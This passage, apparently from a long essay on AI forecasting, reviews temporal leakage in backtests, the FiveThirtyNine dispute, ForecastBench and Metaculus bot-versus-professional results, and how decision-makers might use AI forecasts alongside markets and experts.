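The appendix mentions in passing a December 2023 training cutoff for GPT-4-1106-Preview. If that date is correct, the problem is serious, because the model's training data would cover most of the test period. But when the fine-tuned GPT-4-0613, whose training data end in September 2021, made all the forecasts, the score was only .003 worse than the full system's. Any knowledge of the outcomes that GPT-4-1106-Preview gained in training could therefore have improved the full system's score only slightly.

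The news search is harder to check. Halawi and colleagues used only search services that accept date ranges. When a question's description linked to a web page, the system read the page only if it came from an approved news site and had a publication date within the allowed period. But websites can update an article without changing its date, and pages often show newer headlines beside an old story. Search engines also use newer information to rank old pages. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" and excluded pages from after 2018, the results prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology, which became widely known only during the pandemic.

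In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) measured how often such filters fail. They searched Google and DuckDuckGo for information on about 390 resolved Metaculus questions, with filters set to exclude anything published after each question opened. They then used a language model to check more than 73,000 retrieved pages for information from after that date.

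| Share of questions with at least one such page | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| Major clue to the outcome | 71% | 81% |
| Answer stated directly | 41% | 55% |

One page was a missile database dated 2017 that listed launches up to 2023. The team tested how much this matters on 93 questions for which Google had returned a page stating the answer. A model forecasting these questions scored .242 with clean pages and .108 with pages that gave strong clues or the answer itself.

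That audit covered general web search, not the news services that the Berkeley system used, and El Lahib and colleagues say that leakage may differ elsewhere. They also found less leakage for recent dates, when pages had had less time to change. The Berkeley test took place within months of the events, so it may have had less leakage too. News improved the Berkeley score by only .020, far less than the .134 difference between clean and leaky pages in the audit, so the system probably did not find leaked answers often.

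Leakage can also come from the choice of questions. A backtest in early 2024 can include "Will Sudan experience a civil war before 2036?" only if the question has already resolved, and it can resolve that early only as Yes. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in the Berkeley dataset resolved early in this way. To exploit the pattern, a model would need information that it was in a backtest, but the system's prompts gave the simulated date as today's date. The fine-tuned model might still have learned from its training questions that distant deadlines tend to go with Yes. Paleka and colleagues say they have no proof that fixing these problems would worsen the reported scores.

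Zhang and Stadie (2026) show in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* that a common check for leakage, comparing a model's results before and after its training cutoff, cannot establish that leakage occurred. They applied the check to five leading models using only questions that had resolved after the models' cutoffs, and four still appeared to have leaked. Models legitimately know more about the period just before a question if the question falls near their cutoff, and this produces the same pattern as memorised answers. The Berkeley system looks suspicious by this check, but that is not enough to show leakage. On the validation set, at a date midway between opening and resolution, it scored .165 against the crowd's .160, much closer than in the later test.

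Zhang and Stadie also explain why a little leakage can matter a lot. Suppose an honest forecast is 20% and the event happens, for a score of .64. If a faint memory of the outcome moves the forecast to 60%, halfway to the truth, the score falls to .16, three quarters of the way to a perfect score of 0. They conclude that backtests can still be useful if researchers have something sound to compare against, such as a reliable cutoff date or a similar model that cannot have seen the answers.

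Any leakage would have helped the Berkeley system but not the crowd, because the crowd's members made their forecasts before the events. The true gap may be larger than .030, which weakens the claim that the system nears the crowd but not the finding that it fell short.

### The dispute over superhuman forecasting

Leakage became a public issue in September 2024, when Phan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) announced FiveThirtyNine, a bot made of GPT-4o, a prompt and a web search, in *Superhuman Automated Forecasting*. They reported that the bot was 87.7% accurate on 177 past Metaculus questions, plus or minus 1.4 points, and that the crowd was 87.0% accurate. They called the bot superhuman because it roughly matched a crowd that outperforms most individuals.

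Halawi then ran the bot's published code on 324 other questions that all opened after November 2023. The bot scored .195 against the crowd's .141, according to the discussion under *ai forecasting bots incoming*, the bot's announcement on the forum LessWrong. That gap is almost as large as the one between the bot and someone who always answers 50%.

Halawi also found that GPT-4o could answer questions about events after the cutoff that Phan and colleagues had assumed. It could name McCarthy's successor as speaker, Mike Johnson, whom the House elected in late October 2023, and one of the Metaculus questions was about who would succeed McCarthy. Another reader tested Google's date filter on one of the bot's example questions, whether Israel would attack Iran before May 2024. The first result was an article dated August 2022 that contained updates from April 2024.

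The burden of proof lay with Phan and colleagues, whose lead of 0.7 points was within their own margin of error and came from a test with known leaks. One commenter, however, found the bot's new score so bad that they wanted someone else to check Halawi's method before trusting it. Metaculus invited Phan's team to enter the bot in its live contests, where leakage is impossible because nobody knows the answers yet.

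## Can decision-makers use such forecasts?

Governments and companies already act on forecasts, and Halawi and colleagues hoped their system would make forecasts cheaper and faster to get. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) says that hiring a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. A language model can forecast quickly on almost any subject and write out its reasons, and Halawi and colleagues expected those reasons to let people partly understand the forecast.

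The value of a cheap forecast depends on its accuracy on questions that have not yet been resolved. The Berkeley backtest could not fully establish that accuracy because of temporal leakage.

### Forecasting open questions

Three of the four Berkeley researchers, Chen, Halawi and Zhang, helped build *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025), a test that avoids leakage because people and models forecast only events that have not happened yet. New rounds open every two weeks. Each now has 250 questions from prediction markets and forecasting platforms and 250 that a program writes from data series, such as whether protests in Niger will increase by at least 10% by a certain date. In the first comparison, on 200 questions from July 2024, superforecasters clearly beat the best model, and the models did about as well as the median member of the public.

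*How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, October 2025) reported Brier scores, where lower is better, of .081 for the superforecasters and .101 for GPT-4.5, the best model. GPT-4 had scored .131. These scores are not comparable with the Berkeley system's .179 because they were adjusted for question difficulty. The adjustment was necessary because GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters had no questions in common. The best models were improving by about .016 a year. At that rate, they would match the superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

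In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that it could no longer statistically distinguish several systems from the superforecasters. The best of these, from the company Cassi AI, works much like the Berkeley system, except that another model reads the reasoning behind the forecasts and produces the final one. The test for a difference between this system and the superforecasters gave a p-value of .41, meaning that equally good forecasters would often show a gap at least as large by chance. For entries from xAI and Google DeepMind, the p-values were between .14 and .16. The institute describes the results as more consistent with parity than with a lead for AI.

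By October, superforecasters and the best specialised systems were almost level. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, gives 68.9 for the superforecasters and 68.8 for the systems, on an index where always answering 50% scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100. Ordinary people averaged 62.8, and models without special tuning scored just over 61.

### An old panel and borrowed prices

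Good Judgment disputed the July announcement eight days later in *Not So Fast*. It sells superforecasters' forecasts, so it has a stake in the answer, but its main objection is sound. The human forecasts all date from July 2024, while the AI systems keep improving and answer newer questions. The superforecasters also hardly revised their forecasts and worked largely alone, although earlier experiments had found that teams do better. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges that its extrapolation from 2024 becomes less reliable over time, and it planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

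Another objection is that models' accuracy may come from market prices. For market questions, ForecastBench gives entrants the price from about ten days before forecasts are due. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5 submitted exactly that price on 26 of 122 questions, and that its forecasts correlated at .994 with the prices.

Dominus (2026) calculated in *The Copier Line* that a forecaster who copied every price shown would score about 70.9 on the index for market questions. ForecastBench's own models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, so they would have scored higher by copying it. Of 273 entries on the leaderboard, 204 scored no better than a copier would.

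Dominus also tested 527 entries against the market price on the day forecasts were due, and 442 were significantly worse. Dominus describes this as the price given to entrants, but they were given a less accurate price from ten days earlier. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to demonstrably beating the market, but neither result remains significant after correcting for the number of tests. The superforecasters had also been shown market prices.

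Some systems can forecast well without seeing market prices. Alur and colleagues withheld prices from their AIA Forecaster and blocked the main prediction-market websites. On 76 past ForecastBench market questions, it scored .085, better than the market's .096, and seeing the price improved its score to .075. They caution that access to prices can hide differences between systems that would matter on questions with no market. Governments and companies most need another source of forecasts for those questions.

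### Bots against professionals

Metaculus runs contests, now called FutureEval, in which bots and people forecast the same questions at about the same time. Ten professionals, chosen for their forecasting records on the site, have three days for each question and can discuss it with one another. The bots forecast during the last 90 minutes and cannot see the professionals' answers. Good Judgment's objections about an old panel whose members worked alone therefore don't apply to these contests.

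In the spring 2026 contest, Metaculus chose a team of ten bots by their results on 198 separate questions, then compared the team with the professionals on 99 others. On a yes-or-no question, each team's forecast is the median of its members' forecasts. The score is

100 × ln(bot team's probability / professionals' probability)

where both probabilities are for the outcome that occurred. Zero means a tie, and a negative score means that the professionals did better.

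| Contest | Bot team's average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | |

A score of −20.03 means that when the professionals gave the actual outcome a 50% probability, the bots typically gave it about 41%. With a score of −1.25, the bots would have given it 49.4%, and with −0.26, 49.9%.

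The summer result comes from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December. The contest detected no difference between the teams (p = .935), but the p-value implies a 95% interval of roughly six points either side of the score, so a modest lead for either team remains possible.

In July, Good Judgment had cited these contests as evidence that professionals were winning "by a large margin". This was true of the 2025 results, but Metaculus had not yet published the spring analysis, which appeared in September under the title *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*.

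A user who picks one bot without checking its record still can't count on the accuracy of a team of the best ten. In summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, far worse than the best ten did. Professionals also took the top four places in the individual ranking and six of the top ten, down from nine in spring.

Bots have also done well in the Metaculus Cup, an open tournament with about fifty questions. In spring 2026 people took the first two places and a bot from the company Preseen came third, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. De Neufville (2026) reported in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that a bot was leading the summer tournament on 20 August and that bots held five of the top ten places. De Neufville, who works with Preseen, had written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters.

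### Why markets are harder to beat

A forecast from a panel polled once soon goes out of date, but a market price changes as news arrives, and traders can profit by correcting errors in it. Heavily traded markets are therefore a hard benchmark to beat, especially shortly before the outcome is known.

Alur and colleagues tested the AIA Forecaster against superforecasters and prediction markets. On ForecastBench it scored .1076 and the superforecasters scored .1110, a difference that was not statistically significant. They then had it forecast 322 heavily traded market questions on politics, economics and technology, each on five dates.

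| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 | .1324 |
| AIA Forecaster | .1258 |
| Market price | .1106 |
| AIA Forecaster and market combined | .106 |

The best combination of the AIA Forecaster and the market gave the AIA Forecaster about a third of the weight, with a 95% interval of 12 to 47%. The AIA Forecaster was less accurate than the market but still added useful information, as the Berkeley system did when combined with the crowd forecast. In a live test, the market scored .1111, slightly worse than the AIA Forecaster, but 64 questions were too few to show which was more accurate.

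Superforecasters sometimes forecast more accurately than markets. On the 76 ForecastBench market questions, the superforecasters scored .074 and the market scored .0965, where lower is better. The superforecasters had seen an earlier market price and could improve on it, and ForecastBench includes less heavily traded markets.

News access explains part of the models' disadvantage, but apparently not all of it. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, asked 15 models questions from the prediction market Manifold without letting them search. The models were substantially less accurate than the market, even when Douven used the market price from each model's training cutoff.

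A decision-maker with access to a well-traded market should therefore start from its price and use an AI forecast to adjust it. The two don't independently confirm each other if the AI has read the price. Good Judgment gives an example from a *Financial Times* backtest on US interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system did as well as the market. According to the system's written reasons for one forecast, it had relied heavily on market-based trackers.

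Good Judgment also says that superforecasters beat the market before the September 2025 decision, giving a rate cut a 100% chance while the market stayed in the low 90s. A single decision cannot show which forecaster is better, and the difference in Brier score is small. When the event happens, a 92% forecast, for example, scores 0.0064, while a 100% forecast scores 0.

### People working with a model

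In practice, a person will usually read the AI's forecast and then decide what to believe. Halawi and colleagues left this kind of use to future work. *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024) reports an experiment in which 991 people answered six forecasting questions and could consult a language model. One group had an assistant designed to give good forecasting advice. A second group had one designed to be overconfident and to neglect base rates (how often similar events happen). The control group had a less advanced model that gave no numerical forecasts.

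Both stronger assistants improved accuracy by between 24 and 28% compared with the control group. One question had an unusually large effect on the results. Without it, the good assistant improved accuracy by 41% and the flawed one by 29%, though the researchers had not planned this analysis in advance.

The flawed assistant helped a surprising amount. People may have ignored its worst advice while using its information, or any discussion with a capable model may have helped them think. The experiment could not distinguish between these explanations because the control group's model was both weaker and barred from giving numbers. The average gain also does not rule out over-reliance, since an overconfident assistant can improve most forecasts and still cause a serious mistake on an important one.

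### Forecasts that contradict each other

A decision often depends on several forecasts, which need to be consistent with each other. The Berkeley system forecasts each question separately, and its design doesn't ensure that the probabilities it gives for a question and its opposite add up to 100%. For example, a system might give a 30% chance that a trade deal will be signed and, when asked the opposite question, a 60% chance that it won't. Someone who used those probabilities to price two bets, each paying $1 if correct, would collect 90 cents for selling both and have to pay out $1 whether or not the deal was signed.

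The user can resolve this inconsistency by asking the question both ways and averaging the results. The second answer implies a 40% chance of a deal, so the average is 35%. Averaging doesn't correct an error that both answers share.

Events that affect each other are harder to forecast together. Suppose a recession has a 30% chance and a record stock market has a 60% chance. The chance of both would be 18% if the two were independent, but they probably aren't, and a company planning for both needs a forecast that accounts for the connection. The original ForecastBench tested this by pairing questions and asking for the probability of each of the four combinations of outcomes. These pairs made up half of the models' 1,000 questions, but Karger and colleagues left them out of the human survey to save the experts' time. The comparison with superforecasters therefore covers only single questions.

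### What would a policy change?

Policymakers want to compare what will happen if they act with what will happen if they don't. For this they need conditional forecasts, such as the chance of a recession if the central bank cuts interest rates. Mantic, Preseen and FutureSearch already offer them, but systems that do well on ordinary questions may not do as well on conditional ones. According to Alexander, the Forecasting Research Institute found around late 2025 that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions. Experts whom Alexander consulted in November 2026 thought that AI was still worse than top superforecasters at these questions, and a new test was under way.

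Even an accurate conditional forecast may not give the effect of a policy. Suppose a recession has a 60% chance in a weak economy and a 10% chance in a healthy one, whatever the central bank does. If 80% of rate cuts happen in weak economies, the chance of recession after a cut is

.8 × 60% + .2 × 10% = 50%

If only 20% of decisions not to cut rates are made in weak economies, the chance after such a decision is 20%. The forecasts differ by 30 points although the cut has no effect. Both forecasts are correct as predictions, but a policymaker who read the difference as the effect of cutting rates would make the wrong decision.

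One remedy is to compare the two choices separately in a weak economy and a healthy one. In this example, the difference disappears in both. Real decisions involve many such conditions, and ten yes-or-no conditions produce 1,024 combinations. That is too many for a human panel but feasible for a model. At least one company does something similar, but Alexander knows of no study of how well it works.

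Testing causal forecasts is difficult because nobody can rerun history with a different policy. The Forecasting Research Institute is using the strategy game Freeciv, where researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and observe the result. This shows clearly what the decision caused, though a game is easier to forecast than an economy.

### Distant and vaguely worded questions

Most of the evidence concerns events a few weeks or months away. The Berkeley test could not include forecasts more than about nine months ahead, and the spring Metaculus contest covered questions that resolved between January and May 2026. ForecastBench has questions about its data series up to ten years ahead, but it began in July 2024, so even its first three-year forecasts cannot be scored before July 2027.

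Forecasts of AI progress suggest that forecasters who are accurate on some subjects can be inaccurate on others. Alexander writes that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In summer 2026 they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, famous problems in mathematics, before the end of the year. AI had solved one by November. One such miss could be bad luck, and some experts doubt that there is a general problem, but repeated errors in the same direction are harder to dismiss.

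The need for precise wording also limits how useful these forecasts are. The Berkeley test left out ill-defined questions, but a minister may well want to know whether relations with a neighbour will "deteriorate". Officials must replace this with an observable event, such as the recall of an ambassador before June, to get a forecast that anyone can check. Even if that forecast is accurate, it may not cover a trade dispute that matters more.

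Good Judgment makes a related complaint about ForecastBench, whose market questions have included whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. The company's clients ask instead about new geopolitical situations and emerging risks with little data. Alur and colleagues, who built a competing system, also object to questions about chess ratings and podcast rankings. The Metaculus contests use a wider range of question formats. In spring, 36 of the 99 shared questions required a number or a choice among several outcomes.

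### Use by institutions

Some organisations already work with these forecasts. The investment firm Bridgewater built its own system, the AIA Forecaster. Good Judgment uses AI for tasks ranging from writing questions to writing reports, but always keeps people involved in client work. In its small sample of client questions, it has not found that language models match superforecasters.

In *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026), Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists who monitor American democracy, published probabilities and written reasons from Mantic, Preseen and FutureSearch beside forecasts from experts and the Metaculus community. Readers can compare the arguments and see where the forecasters disagree. To find out whether this improves decisions, researchers would have to compare the choices of people who had the forecasts with those of people who did not. The 991-person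 experiment measured forecasting accuracy, which is only one part of a decision.

Officials who only receive a probability from a machine, even if it is accurate, can also lose the benefits of doing the work themselves. Harford argues that scenario planning is valuable partly because it makes experts and decision-makers think through possible futures together. Harford also cites research by Philip Tetlock, Barbara Mellers and Hal Arkes, who found that taking part in forecasting tournaments tends to reduce political polarisation.
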